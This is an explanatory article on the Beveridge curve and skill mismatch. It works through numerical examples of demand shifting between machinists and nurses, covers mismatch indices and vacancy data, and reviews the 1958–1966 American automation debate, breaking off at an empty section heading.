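# Skill mismatch, unfilled vacancies and the Beveridge curve when demand moves between occupations

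## Unemployment, vacancies and the curve that joins them

Every modern economy has people looking for work and employers looking for people at the same time. The Beveridge curve plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate, and it slopes downward because one is usually low when the other is high. Economists use it as a rough gauge of how well a labour market matches people to jobs. If unemployment and vacancies are both higher than they used to be, something besides a shortage of jobs is probably keeping people out of work.

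One candidate is mismatch, which means that unemployed people and vacancies are distributed differently across occupations, industries or places. A new machine or a surge in imports can cut the demand for machinists while hospitals advertise for nurses, and a laid-off machinist cannot immediately work as a nurse. Observers have repeatedly suspected mismatch, from the American debate over automation around 1960 to the current one over generative AI. They need the curve to test this, but it is hard to read because several things unrelated to skills move it in the same way.

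The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The American household survey counts a person as unemployed if she had no job in the week containing the 12th of the month, searched actively in the previous four weeks and could start work. Someone who has given up looking is outside the labour force, so she is not counted in the rate. The vacancy rate is the number of unfilled jobs that employers are trying to fill, as a share of all jobs, filled and unfilled. Some economists divide by the labour force instead, as in *Beveridgean Unemployment Gap* (Michaillat and Saez, 2020), but the difference is small. Tightness is the number of vacancies per unemployed person.

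### Beveridge, Dow and Dicks-Mireaux

William Beveridge worked on Britain's first government labour exchanges before the First World War, and he thought about unemployment in terms of vacancies from early on. In *Can Unemployment Be Prevented?*, a BBC talk of 1943, he defined full employment as having more vacant jobs than unemployed men, so that some people would still be out of work but anyone who lost a job could find another without delay. His book *Full Employment in a Free Society* (1944) kept this definition but also showed a concern with mismatch. According to *The Beveridge Plan*, a summary by the American campaign group NJFAC, the jobs had to pay fair wages and be where the unemployed could be expected to take them.

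Yashiv (2006) points out in *The Beveridge Curve* that Beveridge's book has detailed figures on unemployment and vacancies, and an analysis that implies a negative relation between them, but no plot or table that sets one against the other.

Christopher Dow and Leslie Dicks-Mireaux, two economists at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, introduced the plot in 1958. British unemployment averaged about 1.5 per cent, and a government that spent too freely would push up prices. *The Remarkable Place of the UV-Curve in Economic Theory* (Rodenburg, 2007) describes how they looked for an early sign of inflation. They could not observe excess demand for goods, so they looked at excess demand for labour. Labour exchanges had recorded unfilled vacancies since 1946, which gave them eleven years of data. The quarterly points from the 1950s lay close to a hyperbola, a curve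 on which unemployment times vacancies stays constant. They had reason to expect the bend, because unemployment cannot fall below zero and so each further rise in demand must reduce it by less.

They then drew a 45-degree line through the origin. On that line unemployment equals vacancies, so demand for labour is neither too high nor too low, and they called the remaining unemployment maladjustment. They attributed it to workers with the wrong skills or in the wrong places, to seasonal swings and to ordinary turnover between firms. More maladjustment meant a curve farther from the origin. For 1956 they found a vacancy rate of 1.7 per cent and maladjustment of 1.2 per cent, which left 0.5 per cent of true excess demand.

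The years 1946 to 1950 did not fit the hyperbola. Either maladjustment had changed or employers had begun to report a different share of their vacancies, and it was not clear from the plot which had happened. Dow and Dicks-Mireaux settled on maladjustment, because Britain was moving from wartime direction of labour back to an open market and the figures for separate industries gave no sign of a steep fall in reporting. Their inference was reasonable but not proven. Economists called the plot the UV curve until the 1980s, when they began to name it after Beveridge.

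### A labour force of 100

Dow and Dicks-Mireaux found a pattern but had little theory to explain it. The modern derivation of the curve starts from the monthly flows of people into and out of work. Elsby, Michaels and Ratner (2015) base most of *The Beveridge Curve*, the standard survey, on this derivation.

Suppose that in a labour force of 100 people, U are unemployed and employers have V vacancies. The separation rate is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month. If it is 0.02, there are 0.02 × (100 − U) separations a month, or 1.9 when U is 5.

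Hires need a formula too. A matching function gives the number of hires that result from given numbers of unemployed people and vacancies. It contains no CVs, commutes or interviews; whatever slows hiring down goes into a single multiplier, the matching efficiency. Here the formula is

hires = 0.38 × √(U × V)

and 0.38 is the matching efficiency. The square root gives unemployed people and vacancies equal weight, and it makes hires double when both double. Doubling of this kind is the usual finding in the literature that Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001), in *Looking into the Black Box*, surveyed. Elsby and colleagues take from that survey a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for the exponent on unemployment and use 0.5 themselves, which is the square root. The other numbers are realistic as well. For the United States after 2007, Ahn and Crane (2020), in *Dynamic Beveridge Curve Accounting*, find an average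 monthly separation rate of 0.020 and a matching efficiency of 0.359, though with a lower exponent on vacancies.

Unemployment holds still when as many people leave it as enter it:

0.02 × (100 − U) = 0.38 × √(U × V)

Economists call this a steady state. When V is fixed at 5 and U is 8, separations are 1.84 and hires are 2.40, so unemployment falls. If U is 3, separations are 1.94 and hires are 1.47, so unemployment rises. The two flows are equal only at U = 5, where each is 1.9. Unemployment therefore ends up at 5 from any starting level, as long as employers keep five vacancies open. Each level of vacancies has its own steady-state level of unemployment, and the Beveridge curve is the set of all these pairs.

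| Vacancies (V) | Unemployed (U) | Separations = hires, per month | Tightness (V/U) | Job-finding rate, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 1.78 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.90 | 1.0 | 38% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.94 | 2.5 | 60% |

The job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. With a labour force of 100, U is also the unemployment rate in per cent, and V is close to the vacancy rate. Five vacancies and 95 filled jobs give a vacancy rate of exactly 5 per cent, while eight vacancies and 96.8 filled jobs give 7.6 per cent.

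The arithmetic reproduces the bend that Dow and Dicks-Mireaux saw. Raising vacancies from two to five reduces unemployment by six people, while raising them from five to eight reduces it by fewer than two. In the slack market, employers fill nearly nine in ten vacancies within the month. With eight vacancies open, they fill about one in four, and most additional vacancies stay open.

An economy's position on the Beveridge curve depends on how many vacancies employers choose to open. *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge-Curve Shifts* (Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues, 2023) represents this choice with a second line, the job creation curve. It slopes upward because employers open more vacancies when unemployment is high, since they can then hire more easily and at lower wages. Stronger demand for what firms sell rotates this line upward, moving the economy along the Beveridge curve toward more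 vacancies and lower unemployment. Weaker demand has the opposite effect.

In this simplified model, nobody enters or leaves the labour force, nobody moves straight from one job to another, and any unemployed person can fill any vacancy.

### Moves, shifts and loops

Suppose a recession makes employers cut vacancies from 5 to 2 per cent of the labour force. Unemployment rises from 5 to 11 per cent, and an unemployed person's monthly chance of finding a job falls from 38 to 16 per cent. That is terrible for the people concerned, but matching has not become any worse. The economy has moved along an unchanged curve, and it will move back up if demand recovers.

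An outward shift, by contrast, means higher unemployment at the same vacancy rate. If matching efficiency falls from 0.38 to 0.30 while employers keep five vacancies open, unemployment settles at 7.6 instead of 5. If efficiency stays at 0.38 but the separation rate rises from 0.02 to 0.025, unemployment settles at 7.4 with the same vacancies. These two economies would look nearly the same on a plot, although hiring has become harder in the first and jobs end more often in the second. They can be distinguished by their hiring flows, since employers hire about 1.85 people a month in the first and about 2.3 in the second.

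Elsby and colleagues apply this test to US data by redrawing the curve with the rate of flow into unemployment held constant. The large outward shift of the 1970s disappears, but the shift after 2008 becomes larger, because the inflow rate was falling by then, which would by itself have moved the curve inward. The two shifts therefore had different causes, though they look much alike in the unadjusted data.

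The usual suspects, most of which Barlevy and colleagues go through, are these:

- mismatch, since vacancies in occupations or places that few unemployed people can reach yield fewer hires;
- search effort, if unemployed people apply for fewer jobs or give up on some of them;
- recruiting effort, if employers advertise but raise their standards or spend less on filling the post;
- separations, since more job losses each month mean more people searching at any level of vacancies;
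- quits, since employed people who want to switch jobs compete with the unemployed for the same vacancies;
- labour-force growth, since newcomers often begin as unemployed.

Only the first of these concerns how jobs and people are spread across occupations, so an outward shift by itself is weak evidence that workers have the wrong skills. To make that case, economists need a separate measure of mismatch.

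The economy can also move off the curve without the curve itself shifting. Firms can withdraw adverts quickly, but unemployed people find work only as fast as employers hire them. In the example of 100 workers, a steady state with 8 unemployed has 2.9 vacancies. If unemployment is rising by 0.2 a month, hires must be 0.2 below separations, and the matching function implies only 2.3 vacancies. If unemployment is falling by 0.2 a month, hires must be 0.2 above separations, which requires 3.6 vacancies. The separation rate and matching efficiency are the same in all three cases. Over a whole cycle, the points move right below the curve during the recession and back left above it during the recovery, tracing an anticlockwise loop. Someone who compares the recovery with the downturn will find more vacancies at the same unemployment rate and may mistake this for an outward shift of the curve.

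A pace of 0.2 points a month is not extreme. The American unemployment rate rose slightly faster than that between the end of 1973 and the spring of 1975, from 4.8 to 8.9 per cent, according to the table of turning points in *Shifts in the Beveridge Curve* (Diamond and Şahin, 2014). Unemployment tends to fall more slowly than it rises, so the upper half of a real loop is usually closer to the curve.

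Diamond and Şahin found that in seven of the eight complete American cycles since 1951, the points moved outward after unemployment peaked. In three of those seven, unemployment later fell below its previous low. In the cycle after 2001, the only one without an outward movement, unemployment did not return to its earlier low. Eight cycles are a small sample, and the comparison does not separate loops from true shifts, but it is reason to be wary of concluding from an outward movement in a recovery that unemployment will stay high for good.

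It would also be a mistake to dismiss every outward movement as a loop. Ahn and Crane split the American record into loops, changes in separations and changes in matching efficiency. They find that loops and separations mattered more than matching in the recessions of the 1970s, the 1980s and 2001, but that matching efficiency did worsen after the early 1990s recession and after 2008. They also find that separations partly hide the loops, because job losses surge in a downturn and push the curve out just when the loop carries the points below it.

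Michaillat and Saez estimate that between 1951 and 2019, apart from a few sudden breaks, a 1 per cent rise in the American unemployment rate went with a fall in the vacancy rate of between 0.84 and 1.02 per cent. Ahn and Crane estimate that the fall would be about 2.7 per cent if separations and matching were held constant. If they are right, the plotted curve is flatter partly because the curve itself shifts during each cycle. The example with 100 workers has a slope of about 1.1 near U = 5, so it is closer to the plotted curve than to Ahn and Crane's.

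### Counting vacancies

Vacancies are harder to identify than unemployed people, because employers sometimes recruit for a post that somebody still holds. Elsby and colleagues cite a 1965 study in Rochester, New York, in which employers had filled 10 per cent of advertised positions before the previous occupant left. Since 2020 economists have also argued over whether a posted vacancy still means what it used to.

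For most of the twentieth century the United States had no regular national vacancy survey. Researchers instead used the help-wanted index, for which the Conference Board, a business research organisation, counted job adverts in newspapers in 51 large cities. One advert could cover several posts, and many jobs were never advertised in a newspaper. The index also changed for reasons unrelated to the labour market. Newspaper mergers and equal-opportunity laws raised it in the 1960s, and the move to online advertising later lowered it. In 1987 the economist Katharine Abraham corrected for such distortions and concluded that much of the Beveridge curve's outward shift in the 1970s was real.

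In December 2000 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics started the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS. By 2014 it covered about 16,000 workplaces a month. Employers report their hires and separations for the month and their job openings on its last day. An opening counts if a position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

JOLTS was a great improvement, but it still misses some vacancies. Steven Davis, Jason Faberman and John Haltiwanger found that as much as 40 per cent of hires in a typical month are made by workplaces that reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. They attribute about two-thirds of these hires to vacancies that opened and closed between two reports. The rest may involve no vacancy as the survey defines it, for example when a good candidate turns up unasked. The survey also under-represents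 young, fast-growing workplaces, and they estimate that this made it understate vacancies by as much as 8.5 per cent between 2001 and 2006.

Online adverts are the third source. The Conference Board began publishing an index of them in 2005, and the economist Regis Barnichon used the trend toward online advertising to join the newspaper index and JOLTS into one series. Diamond and Şahin rely on that series, as do Michaillat and Saez, so any American curve for the years before 2000 is based on rescaled newspaper adverts. Until about 2008, many European countries depended on vacancies that employers chose to register with public employment offices. A change to Britain's registration procedure in 2001 disrupted the figures so badly that the government suspended them for a while.

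JOLTS breaks vacancies down by industry but not by occupation, so it does not record whether a hospital wants a surgeon or a cleaner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sampled vacancies by occupation in a pilot in the mid-1960s. In 1969 it added a question on openings to its survey of manufacturers and postponed the breakdown by occupation. It dropped the question within five years to save money. It left occupations out of JOLTS because collecting them requires larger samples and a more demanding questionnaire.

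Researchers who need the figures can therefore sort online adverts by job title, which best covers the kinds of work that employers advertise online. Or they can impute the figures by dividing each industry's vacancies among occupations in proportion to its current workforce. If 30 per cent of hospital staff are nurses, 30 per cent of hospital vacancies are counted as vacancies for nurses. This method assumes that employers want new staff in the same proportions as their existing staff, which is wrong when demand is moving between occupations.

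## How a shift in demand between occupations moves the curve, with numbers

In the labour force of 100, any unemployed person could take any vacancy. Suppose instead that it consists of 50 machinists and 50 nurses, and that neither can do the other's job. The separation rate is still 0.02 a month, and hires within each occupation are still 0.38 × √(U × V). If employers have 2.5 vacancies in each occupation, then 2.5 people are out of work in each. In total there are 5 unemployed and 5 vacancies, as in the undivided economy.

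Now demand moves. Employers want one machinist and four nurses, so total vacancies stay at five. Unemployment in each occupation settles where hires equal separations:

| | Vacancies | Unemployed | Hires per month | Tightness | Job-finding rate, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 1 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 16% |
| Nurses | 4 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Both | 5 | 7.1 | 1.86 | 0.70 | 26% |

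Unemployment has risen from 5 to 7.1 while total vacancies are unchanged, so the Beveridge curve has shifted outward. Vacancies for machinists fell by 1.5 and their unemployment rose by 3.0, while vacancies for nurses rose by 1.5 and their unemployment fell by only 0.9. The fall was smaller because matching has diminishing returns. When hospitals already have several vacancies for each unemployed nurse, one more advert mostly draws an applicant away from another hospital.

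Each occupation is a half-size copy of the original economy, so on the plot the machinists are at the point on the old curve with 11.0 per cent unemployment and two vacancies per 100 workers, and the nurses are at the point with 3.2 per cent unemployment and eight vacancies per 100 workers. The whole economy is at the midpoint between them. Because the curve bends toward the origin, the midpoint of any two points on it lies farther from the origin than the curve does. If the curve were a straight line, moving demand between occupations of equal size would not shift it.

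The bend also means that small shifts in demand raise unemployment only slightly. If employers had gone only to 2 vacancies for machinists and 3 for nurses, unemployment would have risen from 5 to 5.2. This shift is a third as large as the original one, but it raises unemployment by only about a twelfth as much.

No employer or worker in this example has become worse at hiring or searching. Yet an economist with only the totals (7.1 unemployed, 5 vacancies and 1.86 hires) would calculate that matching efficiency had fallen from 0.38 to 0.31.

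### Two ways to measure mismatch

To separate mismatch from other causes of low matching efficiency, economists compare unemployment and vacancies occupation by occupation. *Structural Unemployment* (Jackman and Roper, 1987) provides the benchmark, defining structural unemployment by its effect on hiring. If the same matching formula holds in every occupation, an economy gets the most hires from its unemployed people when tightness is equal across occupations.

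The hires-lost index is the share of hires that the economy forgoes by departing from this benchmark. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2010), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, derived it by imagining a planner who can send each unemployed person to search in any occupation. Write u for an occupation's share of all unemployed people and v for its share of all vacancies. With the square-root matching formula,

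hires-lost index = 1 − the sum over occupations of √(u × v)

Machinists make up 0.77 of the unemployed and have 0.20 of the vacancies, which gives √(0.77 × 0.20) = 0.39. Nurses make up 0.23 of the unemployed and have 0.80 of the vacancies, which gives 0.43. The sum is 0.82, so the index is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Calculating the shortfall in hires directly gives the same result. If the 7.1 unemployed people were spread evenly over the 5 vacancies, there would be 2.27 hires a month, and the actual figure of 1.86 is 18 per cent lower.

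A loss of 18 per cent of hires raised unemployment by 42 per cent because higher unemployment itself makes jobs harder to find. If the planner sent the unemployed to where the vacancies are, the monthly job-finding rate would rise at once from 26 to 32 per cent. Unemployment would then fall, each remaining job seeker would have fewer rivals, and the rate would rise further, to 38 per cent. Şahin and colleagues call the first step the direct effect and the second the feedback. The index covers only the direct effect, so they calculate mismatch unemployment, here 2.1 percentage points, by simulating the economy month by month with the planner's job-finding rate.

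The movers index answers a plainer question, which is how many of the unemployed would have to change occupation to equalise tightness:

movers index = half the sum over occupations of the gap between u and v, ignoring signs

Both gaps are 0.57, so the index is 0.57. About four of the 7.1 unemployed would have to switch from machining to nursing. Lazear and Spletzer (2012) used this index in *The United States Labor Market*. Şahin and colleagues, who trace it to a suggestion by the economist Jacob Mincer in 1966, think it is much less useful than their own, because it measures how many people are searching in the wrong occupation but not how much this lowers the job-finding rate. The smaller shift, to 2 and 3 vacancies, supports their view. The movers index is 0.19, which sounds like a serious problem, but the hires-lost index is 0.02.

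Both indices depend on assumptions that the example satisfies and real economies do not.

- Everyone searches only in one occupation. Researchers usually assign an unemployed person to the occupation of her last job, and employed people who are looking for another job do not count.
- Equal tightness is the right target. If hiring is 10 per cent more efficient in one occupation, Şahin and colleagues' planner would send it 21 per cent more job seekers per vacancy. They have versions of the index that allow for this and for differences in productivity, and the movers index as Lazear and Spletzer used it does not.
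- Changing occupation costs nothing.
- Vacancies stay the same whatever the unemployed do.

Because of the third assumption, Şahin and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound. Part of the gap between u and v exists because retraining a machinist costs more than it is worth, and no sensible planner would close that part. But the bound holds only for a given list of occupations. Merging machinists and nurses into a single "skilled workers" category would reduce both indices to zero, although the same people would be out of work. The hires-lost index never falls as the categories get finer.

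Skills can also differ within a category, however fine. Şahin and colleagues give the example of web developers in Santa Clara county, California. If there were plenty of vacancies and plenty of job seekers, mismatch would look low even if the job seekers knew only an outdated technology. The simulated economy in *Skill biased reallocation* has unemployed people who look for work in the right industry but lack the skills that firms want there. By the hires-lost calculation, mismatch accounts for only 1 per cent of unemployment at its peak, even though a lack of skills keeps them out of work. A low index is therefore better evidence against mismatch between the researchers' chosen categories than against mismatch in general.

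### When the technology hits the tight occupation

Suppose a second technology arrives that does nurses' work. Hospitals cut their vacancies from four to one, and the number of unemployed nurses rises from 1.6 to 5.5, the same as the number of unemployed machinists. The economy now has 11.0 unemployed people and two vacancies, which puts it back on the original curve. Tightness is 0.18 in both occupations and both indices are zero, so there is no mismatch, but unemployment is more than 50% higher than it was when mismatch was severe.

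If the second technology had affected machinists instead, half a vacancy would have been enough to do nearly the same damage. With 0.5 vacancies for machinists and four for nurses, 9.2 machinists are unemployed and total unemployment is 10.8. This time the economy is far off the curve, since 4.5 vacancies spread evenly between the two occupations would correspond to unemployment of 5.5. The hires-lost index is 0.33.

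A technology that destroys jobs in some occupations increases mismatch if those occupations already had more job seekers than vacancies, or if the two were in balance. If employers there were short of staff, the technology first eases the shortage, and the Beveridge curve may move inward while unemployment rises. The effect on mismatch therefore depends as much on how tight the market was before the technology arrived as on which tasks the technology can do.

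### Why people do not simply move

If four machinists retrained as nurses, tightness would be equal in the two occupations only briefly, because employers keep laying off machinists. With 46 machinists, 54 nurses and the same vacancies as before, unemployment settles at 6.6. For it to return to 5, the labour force has to divide in the same proportion as the vacancies, 20 to 80, so 30 of the 50 machinists have to become nurses. The movers index measures how many unemployed people are in the wrong occupation today, which can be a small fraction of the number of workers who must eventually change occupation.

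Shimer (2005), in *Mismatch*, cites estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of American workers change broad occupation each year, but that most of these moves cancel out. Net mobility, the part that changes the sizes of occupations, is only 1 to 3 per cent a year. At that pace, thirty net moves in a labour force of 100 would take ten to thirty years. The example is not a forecast, because employers would change their vacancies long before then and young people choosing a first career would do some of the adjusting, but it explains how a shift in demand can matter for a decade.

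Retraining is slow partly because workers must give up time and income, and partly because a short course doesn't qualify anyone for a licensed occupation such as nursing. Some occupations are much further apart than others. Bocquet (2024), in *The Network Origin of Slow Labor Reallocation*, used expert ratings of skills to link similar occupations. He found clusters with few links between them, and a small number of "bridge occupations" that connect them. In French administrative data, workers who passed through a bridge went on to occupations with higher wages and lower unemployment. A machinist may therefore be able to enter a growing field through an intermediate job, if one exists and is hiring. Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, estimate from a simulation that such limits on movement raise unemployment by roughly 25 per cent after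 a wave of automation.

Geography is another obstacle. Shimer cites an estimate that moving to a random state costs a 20-year-old American the equivalent of $274,000, which is so high because young people in the data rarely move for higher wages. He also cites work by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz, who found that for five to seven years after a region loses jobs, the main effect is on unemployment there rather than on migration. IZA World of Labor's *Rethinking the skills gap* describes how restrictive recruitment can also keep out workers who have the right skills, and retraining would not help them.

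Rising wages for nurses and falling wages for machinists should speed up the adjustment by giving people a reason to switch. If wages do not move, that reason is missing. Şahin and colleagues cite research by Benedikt Herz and Thijs van Rens in which rigid relative wages explain far more mismatch than moving costs do.

Chodorow-Reich and Wieland (2020), in *Secular Labor Reallocation and Business Cycles*, found a sign of this in the United States. They compared more than 200 urban areas between 1980 and 2014 that, based on their initial mix of industries, had similar expected job growth but different expected reallocation between industries. In a recession, an area with one standard deviation more reallocation had unemployment about 0.5 percentage points higher at the national low point. In an expansion, reallocation made no difference. They explain this with a model in which employers cannot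 easily cut wages. In an expansion, growing industries raise wages and draw workers in. In a recession, wages bunch together, and the adjustment happens entirely through differences in how long people take to find jobs.

In Chodorow-Reich and Wieland's model, reallocation causes the most unemployment when the wage gap between growing and shrinking industries is small. If they are right, this weakens an argument economists often make against mismatch, that a real shortage of skills would show up as fast wage growth in the occupations that lack workers.

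### A Beveridge curve made entirely of mismatch

So far the curve has come from a matching formula, and mismatch has shifted it. Shimer's model has no such formula. His economy has many small labour markets, each one an occupation in a particular place. Workers and jobs land in these markets at random, and within each market they pair up immediately until one side runs out. A market with five workers and three jobs has two unemployed people and no vacancies, and its wage falls to what a worker could get by staying at home. A market with three workers and five jobs has two vacancies and no unemployment, and its wage rises to the full value of what a worker produces. Together, the two markets have two unemployed people and two vacancies, although nobody is searching in either.

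Workers move to another randomly chosen market at a constant rate, and jobs disappear at a constant rate. The only decision is whether to create a job, which a firm does when the expected profit covers the cost. Higher productivity makes firms create more jobs, so more markets have more jobs than workers and fewer have more workers than jobs. Vacancies rise and unemployment falls, which produces a downward-sloping curve.

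Shimer fitted this curve to the United States with only two numbers, the average number of workers and the average number of jobs per market. Unemployment averaged 5.4 per cent and vacancies 2.3 per cent between December 2000 and April 2006, which implies 244.2 workers and 236.3 jobs per market. By chance, a typical market has about 20 more workers than jobs, or 20 more jobs than workers. When he varied the average number of jobs between 233 and 243, the resulting curve ran almost exactly through the monthly data. Choosing 244.2 workers guarantees that the curve passes through the average point, but not that its slope and bend match the data. The market size is also plausible, because it implies about 550,000 markets nationwide, compared with about 740,000 combinations of 800 occupations and some 920 urban areas.

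The model is less accurate on job finding. A 10 per cent rise in tightness raises the job-finding rate by about 2 per cent in the model, and by closer to 3 per cent in American data. The assumption that workers move at random, whatever the wages, is also hard to believe. When Shimer instead had workers avoid markets with a large surplus of workers and firms avoid markets with a large surplus of jobs, the general pattern held.

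The Beveridge curve shifts only if the number of workers per market changes. A change in productivity or in the rate at which firms destroy jobs changes only the number of jobs per market, which moves the economy along the same curve. A country can therefore have a stable Beveridge curve and a great deal of mismatch at once. Halving the numbers of both workers and jobs in each market, as might happen if occupations became more specialised, raises unemployment from 5.4 to about 6.8 per cent and vacancies from 2.3 to about 3.7 per cent.

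Şahin and colleagues point out that a vacancy is an attempt to hire in the matching formula but a failure to hire in Shimer's model. They lean toward the first idea because American job openings last only two to four weeks on average, though they say better data are needed to settle the question.

### When scarce skills put firms off hiring

The nurses' employers in the example kept advertising for four people however long it took, but real firms might give up. A nursing vacancy stayed open for about four months, compared with two and a half when demand was balanced. If an open vacancy costs a hospital $1,000 a month in adverts, interviews and overtime, the cost of hiring one nurse rises from about $2,600 to $4,100, and some posts are no longer worth filling.

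Pascual Restrepo built a theory on this response in *Skill mismatch and structural unemployment* (2015). Technological change creates novel jobs that require different skills from those workers currently have. Firms struggle to find people with the right skills, so they create fewer novel jobs. His doctoral thesis, *Technology and labor markets* (2016), adds that recruiting is also costly because the new skills are not yet standardised.

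The simple example misses two effects. There are fewer jobs even for people who already have the new skills. And with few novel jobs available, workers have less reason to learn the skills, so the shortage lasts. Recessions make all of this worse in Restrepo's model. He also reports evidence from American local labour markets that skill mismatch had a larger effect during recessions and in places where demand for goods and services was depressed.

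Suppose the hospitals stop at three vacancies instead of four, while employers of machinists still have one. Unemployment among nurses is then 2.1 instead of 1.6, and total unemployment is 7.6 with four vacancies. Unemployment has risen by 2.6 from its starting point and vacancies have fallen by one, which looks much like a recession on the plot. But the old curve has 6.1 unemployed at four vacancies, so the economy has moved off it. A fall in total vacancies therefore doesn't rule out mismatch.

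Firms may also post vacancies in the wrong occupations. Şahin and colleagues note that unemployed people in a shrinking occupation make it cheap to hire there, so firms create jobs that the economy needs less. In the example, a firm that wants a machinist finds one within weeks.

These models weaken an older test for reallocation. Blanchard and Diamond (1989) argued that changes in overall activity move unemployment and vacancies in opposite directions, while reallocation moves them in the same direction. Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz had made a similar argument three years earlier, treating a rise in vacancies as the sign of reallocation. But reallocation lowers total vacancies in Chodorow-Reich and Wieland's model, and can do so in Restrepo's. On a panel reported by the Chicago Fed (2011), the economist David Andolfatto similarly argued that a structural shock may appear as a flatter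 curve rather than as a rise in both unemployment and vacancies. High unemployment with few vacancies is still more likely to reflect a recession, but the totals alone cannot rule out mismatch.

### Telling the causes apart

The spread of tightness across occupations is more informative than the totals. In 1966, Mincer suggested plotting each occupation or place as a point, with unemployment on one axis and vacancies on the other. If the points slope upward, the occupations or places with many job seekers also have many vacancies, so the problem is not that people are in the wrong ones. If the points slope downward, as they do for the machinists and nurses, the problem is that job seekers are concentrated where there are few vacancies.

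If every unemployed person in the balanced economy searched a fifth less, unemployment would settle at 6.1 with the same five vacancies. This would also shift the curve outward, but tightness would be the same for machinists as for nurses. More quits have a similar effect when employed people move straight to other jobs. A nurse who leaves one hospital for another fills a vacancy and opens a new one, and no unemployed nurse gets work.

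Growth in the labour force can also put the economy outside the curve, but temporarily. If five newcomers joined the balanced economy and employers kept five vacancies open, unemployment would jump from 5 to 10, then fall to about 5.5 as employers hired them. Whether tightness came to differ between occupations would depend on which jobs the newcomers wanted.

The spread is not a perfect test either, because recessions hit some occupations much harder than others. This widens the spread for a while even if demand has not shifted permanently. The table's predictions are for the first year or two after each change, with everything else equal.

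| Cause | Unemployment | Vacancies | Wages | Spread of tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand shifts between occupations | Up | Up or unchanged; down if scarce skills put firms off | Up in growing occupations relative to shrinking ones, unless wages are rigid | Wider |
| Recession | Up | Down | Weak almost everywhere | Unchanged if all occupations suffer alike; wider for a time if not |
| Lower search effort | Up | Up | Up in most occupations | Little change |
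| More quits to other jobs | Little change, but high for the vacancy rate | Up | Up, most of all for people who switch | Little change, unless a few occupations account for most quits |
| Growth in the labour force | Up at first, then mostly back | Unchanged or up | Weaker where newcomers look for work | Wider only if newcomers crowd into a few occupations |

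## The American automation debate, 1958–1966

American unemployment was 2.9 per cent in 1953 and 4.3 per cent in 1957. In March 1964, after three years of economic expansion, it was still 5.4 per cent. Employers were installing computer-controlled machines over the same period, and many Americans blamed the machines for unemployment. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public. Economists argued over whether the unemployed lacked the skills for the open jobs or whether there were too few jobs of any kind.

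### Killingsworth's twist

Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, made the case for mismatch to a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 1963, and went over it again in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979). Farm employment had fallen sharply since the war, while education, health care and research had grown quickly. He argued that changes like these had twisted the demand for labour, reducing it for workers with little schooling and raising it for the well educated.

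Killingsworth thought that workers had adapted. The number of less-educated workers had fallen, and most people who lost jobs in declining industries had found others. But demand had changed faster than workers had. His evidence was that unemployment rates had risen among less-educated workers and fallen among better-educated ones. This was a serious argument, because a general shortage of jobs should raise unemployment in both groups.

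Killingsworth defined structural unemployment as joblessness caused by basic changes in the economy, and said it usually lasts a long time. He and the government disagreed about whether more spending could remove it without inflation. He expected extra spending to create at least as many jobs for skilled workers as for unskilled ones, so employers would run short of skilled workers while many unskilled workers were still unemployed. In 1963 he forecast that a tax cut might bring unemployment a little below 5 per cent but not to 4. He still supported the cut, but compared it to a one-legged ladder because it came without a serious programme of training and job creation. He repeated all this in April 1965 at the congressional hearings *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965).

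### The case for more spending

Walter Heller, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, presented its fullest reply on 28 October 1963 in a *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower* (1963). The Council accepted that technological change put people out of work, but saw no evidence that this kind of unemployment had grown since the war. It blamed "fiscal drag". As incomes rose in a recovery, tax revenue grew faster than government spending, which took purchasing power out of the economy and ended the recovery early. The Council argued that a large tax cut would remove the drag and bring unemployment to 4 per cent. If particular skills became scarce, it expected employers to do more training and workers to have a better reason to learn. It also predicted that the groups with the highest unemployment, including teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled,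 would gain most.

Its favourite statistics came from a 1961 study for Congress, mainly by the economist Edward Kalachek. He used data from 1948 to 1957 to estimate the unemployment to expect in each occupation and industry at a given national rate, then compared these estimates with the actual figures for 1960. In most of the groups that seemed vulnerable to technology, unemployment was lower than expected. Killingsworth objected that nobody had made the claim Kalachek tested, which was that structural change suddenly raised unemployment after mid-1957 even though demand was adequate. He also thought the occupational categories in the monthly data were too crude. The study weakens the popular idea that automation was emptying the factories, but broad groups such as "blue-collar workers" can hide much mismatch.

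Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had worked for the Council, took up the argument in lectures in Sweden in 1964. He looked for a country where people had recently blamed unemployment on structural change and where demand had then risen. Australia was one, and it had vacancy figures:

| Australia | Unemployed, % of labour force | Vacancies, % of labour force |
|---|---|---|
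| September 1961 | 3 | under 0.45 |
| February 1963 | 2 | 0.6 |
| October 1963 | under 1.5 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the two columns gives at most 1.35, then 1.2, then at most 1.13. The product is constant along the hyperbola that Dow and Dicks-Mireaux drew for Britain, so Australia appears to have moved up along its curve, or slightly inside it. Shortages of some skills came back, but vacancies were not unusually high for the level of unemployment. An Australian economist told Solow that talk of a "hard core" of unemployment had stopped.

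His other case was Denmark, where unemployment fell from 7.8 per cent in the spring of 1957 to 1.5 per cent in the autumn of 1962 among insured workers, and from 13.5 to 2.6 per cent among unskilled workers. The Danish government had expanded technical training, but it said that few of its structural reforms had begun to operate when the boom started.

Solow offered these cases as a kind of experiment that the United States had not yet run. In America, he said, automation had not visibly sped up productivity growth. Output per hour in manufacturing had grown only slightly faster since the war than before it, and fastest just after the war, when unemployment was low.

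### What each side expected of vacancies

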